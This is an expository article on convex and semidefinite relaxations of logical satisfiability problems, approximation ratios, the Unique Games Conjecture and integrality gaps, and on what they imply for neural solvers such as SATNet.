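# What convex relaxations of logical reasoning lose, and when a learned relaxed reasoner can be trusted

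## Satisfiability problems, relaxations and rounding

A convex relaxation turns a logical problem into an optimisation problem by letting its true-or-false variables take values between true and false. Standard methods can solve the relaxed problem even when the original is too hard to solve exactly, but the answer may not correspond to any assignment of true and false. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have used one family of relaxations, semidefinite programs, to find good approximate answers to hard problems. More recently, they have put semidefinite programs inside neural networks, hoping the networks will learn logical rules from examples.

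Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, trained such a network on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, and it then solved 98.3 per cent of 1,000 new ones. They concluded that it "truly learns the rules of the game", and *What must be built in?* (2026) still credits it with the ability to learn them. But the score alone doesn't show whether the network learned the rules. It may have learned them and sometimes made mistakes in applying them, or it may have learned something else that agrees with the rules on most puzzles of the kind it trained on but would differ from them on others. Deciding between these explanations takes some knowledge of what a relaxation can represent and where it goes wrong.

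### Clauses and constraints

A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", so a single true literal satisfies it. The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula; MAXSAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Take four clauses on two variables:

(x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂)

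Each of the four possible assignments violates exactly one clause, so the answer to SAT is "no" and the answer to MAXSAT is 3.

SAT and MAXSAT can differ greatly in difficulty. *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (Brady, 2022) records that when every clause has two literals, an algorithm can solve SAT in time proportional to the length of the formula. MAXSAT is NP-complete even with this restriction, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

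SAT is one case of a constraint satisfaction problem, or CSP. A CSP has variables with finitely many possible values, and constraints that each limit which combinations of values a small group of variables may take. In SAT there are two values, and each clause forbids one combination. Colouring a map so that neighbouring regions have different colours is a CSP, and so is XOR-SAT, where each constraint fixes whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Sudoku is a CSP with 81 variables, each with nine possible values, where the cells in a row, column or box must all differ. It can be written as a SAT problem with 729 variables, one for each pairing of a cell with a digit.

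### Setting everything to one half

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not, because it leaves out the points between them. Convexity matters because, when an optimisation problem has a convex feasible set and a suitable objective, such as a linear one, any solution that no small step can improve is the best possible.

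A relaxation enlarges the set of permitted solutions and extends the score to the added ones. It keeps every original solution with its original score, so the best relaxed score is an upper bound on the best true score, though the bound may be too loose to be useful.

The simplest relaxation of MAXSAT is linear, and its bound can be useless. Goemans and Williamson (1994), in *New 3/4-Approximation Algorithms for the Maximum Satisfiability Problem*, let each variable take any value y between 0 and 1. A clause's score is the sum of its literals, capped at 1, where a plain variable counts as y and a negated one as 1 − y. When every variable is 0 or 1, this is ordinary logic. But if every variable is 1/2, each literal contributes 1/2, so every clause with two or more literals counts as fully satisfied, regardless of the formula. The four clauses above then score 4, although at most 3 can be satisfied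 at once. Goemans and Williamson call the relaxation "vacuous" in this case.

In the linear relaxation, setting a variable to one half does not satisfy a clause with only one literal. The printed digits of a Sudoku are such clauses, and they force some other values. Once a solver has followed up every forced value without finding a contradiction, the remaining clauses all have at least two literals, so setting their variables to one half satisfies them. The linear relaxation can therefore expose a contradiction only where following forced values would also expose it.

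### The largest cut of a triangle

Semidefinite programs do better by keeping track of pairs of variables, which is easiest to see in the largest-cut problem. The goal is to split a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Steurer's *Approximation & Complexity* writes this as a CSP in which each edge is a constraint that its two ends differ. In a triangle, at most 2 edges can run between the groups, since two of the three points must share a group.

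Each point i has a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1 depending on its group. An edge between points i and j scores (1 − yᵢyⱼ)/2, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. Goemans and Williamson's *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995) replaces each number yᵢ with a vector vᵢ of length 1, and each product yᵢyⱼ with the inner product vᵢ·vⱼ, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Every split into two groups is still a special case, in which all the vectors lie on one line and the two groups point in opposite directions. In two or more dimensions, the vectors can also point in many other directions.

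For the triangle, three unit vectors can be placed in the plane at 120 degrees to one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each edge scores (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75 and the three together score 2.25. This is the maximum because the squared length of v₁ + v₂ + v₃, which is 3 plus twice the sum of the three inner products, cannot be negative. That sum is therefore at least −3/2, and the score is at most (3 + 3/2)/2 = 2.25. The relaxation exceeds the true optimum of 2 by 0.25.

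The relaxed problem is convex when stated in terms of the vectors' inner products, even though the surface of a sphere is not convex. The score depends only on the table of these inner products, which is a symmetric matrix with 1s on the diagonal. The matrix is also positive semidefinite, because for any numbers c₁, c₂ and so on, the sum of its entries multiplied by cᵢcⱼ is the squared length of c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, which is never negative. The average of two matrices with these properties also has them, so such matrices form a convex set, and the score is linear on it. Algorithms can optimise the score over this set to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. A true split gives a matrix of rank one with every entry +1 or −1, and *On solving the MAX-SAT using sum of squares* (Sinjorgo and Sotirov, 2023) describes the relaxation as the result of dropping the rank-one requirement.

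A blend of true splits could give any one pair of points in the triangle the entry −1/2, but not all three pairs at once, so the relaxed solution can't be read as uncertainty about which split to choose. An entry of −1/2 would mean that each pair differs three times in four, which makes an average of 2.25 differing pairs out of three, but no split has more than two. Blending the three best splits in equal shares gives each pair the entry −1/3 and a score of 2, the highest any blend can reach.

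### The truth vector

Swapping the two groups of a cut changes nothing, whereas swapping true and false changes a formula. Goemans and Williamson therefore add one more vector, v₀, and count a variable as true to the extent that its vector points the same way. Wang and Kolter (2018), in *Low-rank semidefinite programming for the MAX2SAT problem*, call it the "truth direction"; truth vector is the shorter name. The clause (x₁ or x₂) then scores

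(3 + v₀·v₁ + v₀·v₂ − v₁·v₂)/4

and for a negated variable the sign of its vector flips. When all the vectors lie on one line, this is 1 if either variable is true and 0 if both are false.

The scores of the four clauses from the earlier example sum to 12/4 = 3 for any vectors, because the inner products cancel. The semidefinite relaxation therefore gives the correct value here, which the linear one did not. This is partly luck. For the clause (x₁ or x₂) alone, placing v₁ and v₂ at 60 degrees on either side of v₀ gives a score of (3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 1.125, so the clause counts as more than satisfied. This is the same arrangement as in the triangle example, since v₁, v₂ and −v₀ are at 120 degrees to one another.

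Capping each clause's score at 1 would remove that excess, but it would not fix the overestimate on the triangle, where three variables must all differ from one another. This requirement takes two clauses for each pair, six in all, and a truth assignment can satisfy at most five. The linear relaxation scores 6 and the semidefinite one 5.25. When the truth vector is at right angles to the other three, each clause in the semidefinite relaxation scores 0.875, which is already below the cap.

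### Rounding with a random plane

Rounding turns the vectors back into an assignment. Goemans and Williamson cut the sphere with a random plane through its centre (a hyperplane, in higher dimensions) and put the vectors on one side into one group and the rest into the other. The chance that the plane separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. For the triangle, this cuts each edge with probability 2/3, so two edges are cut on average. In fact every draw cuts exactly two, because three vectors at 120 degrees never all fall on the same side and one is always separated from the other two. Rounding therefore finds a best split of the triangle, even though no split attains the relaxed score.

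For a formula, random-plane rounding makes a variable true if its vector lands on the same side of the plane as the truth vector. Thresholding, which Wang, Donti and colleagues also allow, takes less computation and makes a variable true if its vector is closer to the truth vector than to its opposite. The two methods can give quite different results. In the six-clause formula with the truth vector at right angles to the rest, each variable's vector is equally close to the truth vector and its opposite, so thresholding can't choose a value. The random plane gives each variable even odds of being true, but it rounds the vectors jointly and satisfies five clauses every time.

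### Why neural networks want relaxed logic

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them with adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result on. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes training as comparing the final output with the right answer, measuring the error as a single number, and changing the weights to reduce it. The gradient shows which way to change each weight by giving the rate at which the error changes when that weight alone changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all these rates from the last layer to the first, and *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) notes that the computation for one training step is then only proportional to that needed to produce the output.

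Gradient descent cannot learn through ordinary logic, because a small change in a weight usually leaves every variable's truth value, and therefore the error, unchanged. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that discrete variables make the gradient zero almost everywhere. Relaxing the logic restores a nonzero gradient. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks of logic gates in which the product a₁a₂ replaces "a₁ and a₂" during training. The product matches "and" when each input is 0 or 1, and between those values it rises with a₁ at the rate a₂. After training, each node becomes a discrete gate again.

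The product is smooth but not convex, and gradients require only smoothness. Some designs add convexity. The layer in *SATNet* solves a semidefinite relaxation of MAXSAT whose clause coefficients are the layer's weights. This problem is convex when the weights are fixed, but that does not guarantee that training will find good weights.

### Three separate losses

Logic can go missing at three points on the way from a rule to an answer, and the remedies have little in common.

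Encoding loss comes before anything continuous enters. A semidefinite program scores products of two variables at a time, but Sinjorgo and Sotirov show that the exact truth value of a clause with k literals is a polynomial of degree k. Two literals fit perfectly and three do not. Wang and Kolter substitute a quadratic penalty for longer clauses. With n literals of which t are true, it equals

((2t − n − 1)² − (n − 1)²)/4n

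For a clause of three literals, the quadratic penalty is correctly 1 when none is true and 0 when one or all three are. When exactly two are true it is −1/3, although it should also be 0. This can make an assignment that breaks a clause score better than one that satisfies them all, as happens with the five clauses (a or b or c), (a or not b or not c), (not a or b or not c), (not a or not b or c) and (d or not a or not b). Setting every variable to true satisfies all five, for a total penalty of 0. Setting every variable to false breaks the first clause but makes exactly two literals true in each of the other four, for a lower total of −1/3. The error occurs even though neither assignment uses fractional values.

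The triangle is an example of relaxation loss. The quadratic score is exact on every true split, and the loss appears only when vectors are allowed to leave the line. The size of this loss is usually called the integrality gap.

The last kind of loss comes from rounding. The triangle has no rounding loss, but the Petersen graph does. That graph has ten points and fifteen edges, with three edges at each point. Its largest cut has 12 edges and its relaxed optimum is 12.5, but a random plane cuts only about 11 edges on average. Goemans and Williamson credit Leslie Hall with noticing how poorly rounding does on this graph. Drawing many planes and keeping the best result, as they did with fifty planes in their experiments, often recovers some of the loss, but it can't correct a quadratic score that ranks the wrong assignment first.

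## What an approximation ratio promises

Random-plane rounding always finds a maximum cut of the triangle, but on the Petersen graph its average cut is smaller than the maximum. Goemans and Williamson bounded this average shortfall for any graph by analyzing a single edge.

### The worst angle

Suppose the vectors at the two ends of an edge form an angle of θ radians. A random plane separates them with probability θ/π, and the edge's relaxed score is (1 − cos θ)/2. Dividing the probability by the score gives the fraction of the relaxed score that rounding preserves on average.

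| Angle | Chance of a cut | Relaxed score | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| 150° | 0.833 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fraction is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when tan(θ/2) = θ. The solution is about 2.331 radians, or 133.6 degrees, and the fraction there is 0.87856.

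So rounding cuts each edge of any graph with probability at least 0.878 times that edge's relaxed score. One plane decides all the edges at once, so the outcomes are not independent, but the average number of edges cut is still the sum of these probabilities. That average is therefore at least 0.878 times the relaxed total. The relaxed total is never below the best true cut, so rounding also achieves at least 0.878 of the best cut on average.

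This number is the method's approximation ratio, the fraction of the best possible score that it is guaranteed to reach on every instance. Choosing each point's side by a coin flip already cuts half the edges on average. Huang (2024) notes in *New Results on the Approximability of Some Classical Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that before Goemans and Williamson, nobody had proved a constant ratio above one half for this problem.

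The Petersen graph comes close to the worst case. In its symmetric relaxed solution, every edge has an angle of about 132 degrees, so a random plane cuts 10.98 edges on average. That is 0.878 of the relaxed score of 12.5, but 0.915 of the true best cut of 12. The guarantee uses the relaxed score because the true optimum of a large graph is usually unknown, so rounding looks worse than it is whenever the relaxed score exceeds that optimum. Most graphs also have edges at a mixture of angles, and few may be near the worst-case angle of 134 degrees. For example, if some cut contains 99 per cent of the edges, a bound in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the average rounded cut contains at least about 94 per cent.

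### Two literals and three

The same rounding gives 0.878 for MAX-2SAT, where each clause has at most two literals. *On the Mysteries of MAX NAE-SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lists later improvements by Feige and Goemans, then Matuura and Matsui, and finally Lewin, Livnat and Zwick, who reached 0.940 in 2002. The 0.940 figure rests on numerical calculation. Huang points out that it came without a rigorous guarantee and sets out a plan for proving it.

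For MAX-3SAT, where each clause has at most three literals, Karloff and Zwick obtained a ratio of 7/8 from a semidefinite program. If every clause has three literals on different variables, setting each variable by a coin flip, without looking at the formula, also satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Each clause rules out only one of the eight combinations of its variables' values, so it fails one time in eight. The relaxation helps only because some clauses may be shorter. Coin flips satisfy a two-literal clause three times in four and a single literal half the time.

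Every formula with fewer than eight clauses, each with exactly three literals, is satisfiable. A random assignment breaks each clause with probability 1/8, so it breaks at most 7/8 of a clause on average. Some assignment must do at least as well as the average, and it can't break a fraction of a clause, so it breaks none. A formula with eight clauses can be unsatisfiable. For example, if it consists of the eight possible clauses on three variables, every assignment breaks exactly one.

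Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when the formula is known to be satisfiable. His proof is a reduction, a fast procedure for turning one problem into another. It turns any SAT formula into one with exactly three literals in each clause. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the new clauses, for any positive ε fixed in advance.

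Suppose an algorithm could always find an assignment that satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses when the formula is satisfiable. We could then solve SAT by running it on the new formula and counting the satisfied clauses, which would show whether the original formula was satisfiable. Finding such an assignment is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

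Creating the gap between 1 and 7/8 is the hard part of the construction. Ordinary reductions turn an unsatisfiable formula into one where an assignment may violate only one clause out of millions. Håstad's reduction starts from the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, which shows how to rewrite an unsatisfiable formula so that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

Khot, Tulsiani and Worah (2018), in *A Characterization of Approximation Resistance*, call constraints of this kind approximation resistant, meaning that no efficient algorithm beats random guessing by a fixed margin, even on instances that are almost entirely satisfiable. No constraint on two true-or-false variables is resistant. A constraint on three is resistant exactly when it is satisfied by every combination with an odd number of true values, or by every combination with an even number. A three-literal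 clause is resistant because any combination with an odd number of true literals has at least one.

Less is known about formulas that mix clauses of many lengths. Random guessing does well on long clauses, while short ones need the relaxation and a different rounding, and Huang doubts that one rounding can work for both. He considers whether a 7/8 algorithm exists for such formulas to be arguably the most interesting open question in the area. Brakensiek and colleagues studied a related problem in which each clause needs at least one true and one false literal. They showed that, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture (discussed below), mixing clauses of lengths three and five lowers the best achievable ratio to at most 0.8739, which is below 7/8.

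### A high score for an unsolved puzzle

An approximation ratio compares the number of clauses an assignment satisfies with the largest number that any assignment could satisfy. If all 800 clauses of a formula can be satisfied together, an assignment that violates 100 of them exactly meets a 7/8 guarantee, but it is useless to someone who needs every clause satisfied.

Sudoku shows how little a high score can mean. Each of the 81 cells must differ from 20 others, which makes 810 pairs of cells. Each pair needs nine clauses, one per digit, to forbid the two cells from sharing that digit, for 7,290 clauses. Another 81 clauses require every cell to hold at least one digit. These two groups are enough to encode the rules, because the nine cells in a row, column or box must hold exactly one digit each if none is empty and no two share a digit. A puzzle with 30 printed digits adds 30 single-literal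 clauses, bringing the total to 7,401.

Leaving all 51 blank cells empty satisfies 7,350 of the puzzle's 7,401 clauses, or 99.3 per cent. The printed digits are in place and no two cells conflict, so the only broken clauses are the 51 that require each blank cell to hold a digit. A finished grid with one wrong digit in a cell that was blank satisfies even more clauses, breaking only two or three, but it is not a solution either.

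An answer with a high score can also be far from any solution. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, one clause requiring x₁ to be true, and 99 clauses of the form (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₂ or x₃) and so on, each requiring a variable to be true if the previous one is. The only assignment that satisfies every clause sets every variable to true. Setting every variable to false breaks only the first clause, so it satisfies 99 per cent of the clauses even though every variable is wrong.

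Wang, Donti and colleagues reported that SATNet solved 98.3 per cent of boards, where a single wrong digit made a board a failure. In that respect, the measure is far more demanding than any approximation ratio. But it is an average over one collection of puzzles, while a ratio holds for every instance, so neither can replace the other.

### Unique games

Håstad's theorem settled MAX-3SAT, but for some other problems a gap remained between the best algorithm and the best hardness result. For the largest cut, algorithms reached a ratio of 0.878, while the best hardness result ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. For MAX-2SAT the two figures were 0.940 and 21/22, or about 0.955. A better algorithm might have existed for either problem.

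In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close them. It concerns a CSP called unique games, in which each variable has k possible values and each constraint matches every value of one variable with exactly one value of another. For example, if the constraint is x₁ − x₂ = 3, with arithmetic modulo 10, then once x₁ has a value, only one value of x₂ fits. *Hardness of Approximation* traces the word "unique" to this property. Finding the largest cut is a unique game with k = 2, since fixing one end of an edge determines what the other end should be.

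A unique game is easy to solve when all its constraints can be satisfied together. An algorithm can pick a variable, try each of its k values, and follow the constraints to every variable connected to it. One of the k attempts must succeed. But if even a few constraints have to fail, this method can perform badly, because following a single faulty constraint can give wrong values to all the variables reached through it.

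Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, state the conjecture as follows: for every ε greater than 0 there is a number k such that, for unique games with at most k values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games in which at most a fraction ε can. The number of values has to grow as ε shrinks, because random guessing satisfies one constraint in k on average. Fei and colleagues note that the best earlier evidence was a theorem with one half in place of 1 − ε.

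### One relaxation for every kind of constraint

The conjecture is so important because of a theorem that Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 about the basic SDP, a standard semidefinite program that can be written down for any CSP. In *How to Round Any CSP*, Raghavendra and Steurer define this program using a probability distribution for each constraint and a vector for each value of each variable. Each distribution covers the possible assignments to the constraint's variables, so a clause of three literals gets eight probabilities that add up to 1. The inner products of the vectors must match the probabilities that the distributions give to single values and to pairs of values. The relaxed score is the sum, over all constraints, of the probability that an assignment drawn from the constraint's distribution satisfies it.

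The basic SDP rules out the earlier arrangement of vectors that gave the clause (x₁ or x₂) a score of 1.125, because that arrangement would give "both false" a probability of −1/8. But it still scores the earlier triangle at 2.25, because each edge has its own distribution and nothing requires these three distributions to come from a single distribution over all three points.

Raghavendra showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm for any CSP has a better approximation ratio than the basic SDP. He proved that if the relaxed score on some instance is a fraction c of the constraints, but the best true assignment satisfies only a fraction s, then under the conjecture it is NP-hard to distinguish instances of the same CSP in which almost c can be satisfied from those in which barely more than s can. The best ratio a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve is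 therefore the lowest ratio of true to relaxed optimum over all instances of the CSP, which is one way to measure the integrality gap.

The other half of the optimality claim needs a rounding method that reaches this ratio. Raghavendra and Steurer gave one that works for every CSP, without assuming the conjecture. It projects the vectors at random into a space with a fixed number of dimensions, merges variables whose vectors land close together, and solves the resulting small instance by brute force. For a fixed accuracy ε, the running time is polynomial in the size of the instance, but it grows doubly exponentially in a power of 1/ε, which makes the method impractical. Huang adds that the theorem does not give the best ratio for a particular CSP, and that calculating it this way is infeasible in practice.

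The theorem covers the basic SDP, which represents a three-literal clause exactly. It does not cover the quadratic penalty that Wang and Kolter use for longer clauses, because that penalty can rank assignments wrongly even before it is relaxed.

### The proof of October 2026

An unreleased OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, in a proof the company published on 6 October 2026. The abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes the proof as a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the reduction turns a satisfiable formula into a game in which at least a 1 − ε fraction of the constraints can be satisfied at once, and an unsatisfiable formula into a game in which at most a δ fraction can. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a 475-file formalization of the full statement in the proof language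 Lean, which includes new formal proofs of the PCP theorem and of one of Håstad's hardness theorems.

The same release has a separate proof, which does not use the conjecture, that it is NP-hard to beat the Goemans-Williamson ratio for the largest cut by any fixed margin. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, as saying that there are also direct proofs for all CSPs.

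Before this, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell had derived the result for the largest cut from the conjecture. The numbers in their theorem come from the worst angle, 133.6 degrees, where an edge has a relaxed score of 0.845 and a 0.742 chance of being cut. If the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to tell a graph with a cut containing about 84.5 per cent of its edges from one in which every cut contains at most about 74.2 per cent. Austrin had also derived a hardness result for MAX-2SAT from the conjecture, and it matches the ratio of Lewin, Livnat and Zwick.

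| Problem | Coin flips | Best ratio reached | NP-hard to beat, before October 2026 | NP-hard to beat, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cut | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| MAX-2SAT, two literals per clause | 0.750 | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| MAX-3SAT, three literals per clause | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Many papers state their results "assuming the Unique Games Conjecture", and readers can now drop that phrase. Papers from the weeks after the release still include it. In *Graph Partitioning with Demands*, Szyfelbein and Dereniowski (2026) keep the assumption for two of their lower bounds but note that a correct proof would make it unnecessary. The assumption that P differs from NP remains, as it does for Håstad's theorem.

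One consequence is discouraging for logical reasoning in particular. Khot and colleagues cite a theorem of Austrin and Håstad that the vast majority of constraints on many variables are approximation resistant, meaning that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than setting the variables at random. The theorem originally relied on the conjecture but has since been proved without it.

The proof also implies that, if P differs from NP, no stronger relaxation that runs in polynomial time can improve on these ratios in the worst case, though stronger relaxations can still help on particular instances. Some researchers had hoped for more. As late as July 2026, the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) described a relaxation from the sum-of-squares hierarchy as one of the strongest candidates to refute the conjecture.

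The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. NP-hardness alone does not establish this. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that later in October OpenAI announced a disproof by one of its models and published a Lean formalization. Even a correct disproof would not show that P equals NP, and the ratios above concern only polynomial time.

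### What the limit means for a trained network

These theorems are about algorithms, meaning single procedures that handle inputs of every size. A trained network with fixed weights and finite precision does not quite fit that definition, because it is a fixed circuit that takes inputs of one size. Somebody could train a separate network for each size, and training might in principle find weights that no fast procedure could have calculated. Assuming P ≠ NP does not rule this out.

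A slightly stronger assumption does, namely that some problems in NP cannot be solved by any family of circuits, one for each input size, whose size grows only polynomially. It is stronger because any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into such a family. Most complexity theorists believe it. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that if it were false, a hierarchy of problem classes built on top of NP, which researchers expect to be distinct, would collapse to its second level.

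With this assumption, the worst-case limit carries over to networks. Suppose that for each formula size, there were a polynomial-size network that always satisfied more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses whenever the formula was satisfiable. We could then decide whether any 3SAT formula is satisfiable by applying Håstad's reduction, feeding the result to the network of the right size, and counting the clauses that its answer satisfies. The reduction and the counting take polynomial time, so they can be written as polynomial-size circuits. Combined with the network, they form a polynomial-size circuit for 3SAT, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for the largest cut and, through the deterministic reduction to unique games, for other CSPs. It holds regardless of how the network was trained or on how much data.

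The limit concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it does not apply to a network that accepts only nine-by-nine Sudoku grids. There are finitely many such puzzles, and an ordinary search program solves them all within some fixed time, so some fixed circuit does as well. Complexity theory does not settle whether training will find such a circuit. For unique games, Xie notes that the reduction's exponent and its number of values are both "tower-like", meaning comparable to a stack of repeated exponentials. The hard instances that the reduction constructs are far larger than anything a network will be given.

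NP-hardness means that any fast method must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be nothing like the ones people care about. A network can therefore beat a ratio of 0.878 on every graph in a test set without contradicting any theorem. The theorems also don't explain why a network fails on easy puzzles.

An approximation ratio compares an answer with the best answer to the formula the solver was given. A layer such as SATNet learns its formula in training, so even a perfect ratio would mean only that the layer's answers fit the clauses it learned, which may not be the rules of Sudoku.

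## Integrality gaps and what stronger relaxations recover

Even a layer that has learned exactly the right rules solves a relaxation of them, and a relaxation can give contradictory rules a perfect score. The integrality gap measures this kind of error and does not depend on rounding. On a given instance, it is the relaxed optimum minus the best score of any Boolean assignment, which is 2.25 − 2 = 0.25 for the triangle and 12.5 − 12 = 0.5 for the Petersen graph.

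An approximation ratio, by contrast, describes the assignments a method produces. Bun's *CSPs, Proofs, and LP Hierarchies* distinguishes optimisation (finding a good assignment) from certification (proving that no assignment scores above some bound). The approximation ratio concerns optimisation, while the integrality gap concerns certification. A relaxed optimum of 12.5 proves that no cut of the Petersen graph has more than 12.5 edges, and the gap measures how far this bound exceeds the size of the largest cut.

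The gap limits what rounding can guarantee. Barak, Kindler and Steurer (2012), in *On the Optimality of Semidefinite Relaxations for Average-Case and Generalized Constraint Satisfaction*, compare the score of a relaxed solution with the score of the assignment obtained by rounding it. Rounding produces an actual assignment, so its score can't exceed the true optimum. If the true optimum on some instance is only half the relaxed one, no rounding method can guarantee more than half of the relaxed score. Over a whole class of problems, the worst gap equals the best guarantee, by Raghavendra's theorem. On a single instance the two can differ completely, and parity constraints are the simplest example.

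### The basic SDP, written out

Raghavendra and Steurer's version of the basic SDP has a vector for every value of every variable. When variables have only two values, an equivalent but simpler form has a unit truth vector v₀, a unit vector vᵢ for each variable, and, for each constraint on k variables, a probability distribution over the 2ᵏ assignments to those variables.

Let yᵢ be +1 when variable i is true and −1 when it is false. For every constraint, the averages under its distribution must satisfy

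average of yᵢ = v₀·vᵢ for each variable i in the constraint

average of yᵢyⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ for each pair i, j in the constraint

As before, the score is the sum of the probabilities that each constraint is satisfied under its own distribution. For variable i, the vector for true is (v₀ + vᵢ)/2 and the vector for false is (v₀ − vᵢ)/2. The squared length of each vector is the probability of that value.

Suppose two constraints share a pair of variables. The averages of yᵢ, yⱼ and yᵢyⱼ determine the probabilities of all four combinations of the pair, so the two constraints' distributions must agree on that pair. But if the constraints share three variables, their distributions may disagree on the joint probabilities of all three.

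### Two equations that contradict each other

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the equations

x + y + z = 0 (mod 2)

x + y + z = 1 (mod 2)

The even equation requires an even number of the three variables to be true, and the odd equation requires an odd number. Every assignment satisfies exactly one of them, so the true optimum is 1.

In the basic SDP, let the even equation's distribution give probability 1/4 to each of 000, 011, 101 and 110, and let the odd equation's distribution give 1/4 to each of 100, 010, 001 and 111. Each distribution satisfies its own equation with certainty. Under both of them, every variable is true half the time, and every pair of variables takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each. All the averages in the two conditions are therefore zero, and these vectors match them:

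v₀ = (1, 0, 0, 0)

v_x = (0, 1, 0, 0)

v_y = (0, 0, 1, 0)

v_z = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The four vectors are orthonormal, so their matrix of inner products is the identity, and the score is 2 out of 2. No system of parity equations can have a larger gap, because setting the variables by coin flips satisfies half the equations on average, and the true optimum is therefore at least half of them.

Random-plane rounding is still optimal here. A random plane places orthogonal vectors on its two sides independently, so each variable is set by its own coin flip, and every outcome satisfies one equation, the most possible. Without the odd equation, the same four vectors are still an optimal relaxed solution, with a score of 1, and the gap is zero because the even equation is satisfiable. But rounding these vectors now satisfies that equation only half the time.

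| Instance | Relaxed optimum | True optimum | Average after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, largest cut | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Petersen graph, largest cut | 12.5 | 12 | 10.98 |
| Even equation alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even and odd equations | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The even equation alone has other optimal relaxed solutions, including the true assignment 000, and rounding would lose nothing if the solver returned that one. But even when the relaxed optimum equals the true optimum, the vectors may not contain a usable answer.

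An obvious repair is to make constraints on the same variables share one distribution. This catches the contradictory pair but not a contradiction spread over several groups of variables, such as

a + b + c = 0

a + d + e = 0

b + d + f = 0

c + e + f = 1

Each variable appears twice, so adding all four equations modulo 2 gives 0 = 1. But any two equations share only one variable, so there are no shared triples to reconcile. Seven mutually orthogonal vectors, one for each variable and one for truth, again score 4 out of 4, although at most three equations can hold at once.

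### Sums of squares

A stronger relaxation has to keep larger groups of variables consistent. The sum-of-squares hierarchy, also known as the Lasserre hierarchy, does this in steps numbered by degree. Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer (2014), in *Lower bounds on the size of semidefinite programming relaxations*, define the degree-d bound on a score f as the smallest number c for which c − f equals a sum of squares of functions of degree at most d/2 whenever every label is +1 or −1. Since squares are never negative, this equality proves that no assignment scores above c.

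For the triangle, the number of cut edges is

f = (3 − y₁y₂ − y₁y₃ − y₂y₃)/2

and multiplying out, with each yᵢ² replaced by 1, confirms that

2.25 − f = ((y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2)²

The function inside the square has degree 1, so this is a degree-2 proof that no cut exceeds 2.25, the same bound that the three vectors at 120 degrees gave. At degree 4 the squared functions may contain products of two labels. Let

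q = (1 + y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃)/4

which is 1 when all three points are in the same group and 0 otherwise. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, and 2 − f = 2q². Degree 4 therefore proves the exact bound of 2 and closes the gap.

The relaxed solution for the triangle corresponds to giving a weight of 3/16 to each of the six labellings that split the points and −1/16 to each of the two that don't. These weights add up to 1 and give each pair the required average of −1/2, but they also give an average of 2.25 cut edges, which is impossible with real probabilities. Lee and colleagues call such a set of weights a pseudo-density. A degree-d pseudo-density can have negative weights, but the average of the square of any function of degree up to d/2 must be at least 0. Degree 4 excludes the triangle's weights because they make the average of q² equal to −1/8.

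The degree-d relaxation assigns a vector to each group of up to d/2 variables, including the empty group, whose vector is v₀. The inner product of two groups' vectors stands for the average product of all their labels, where a label that appears in both groups cancels. These inner products assign one number to every group of up to d variables, and all constraints must use the same numbers.

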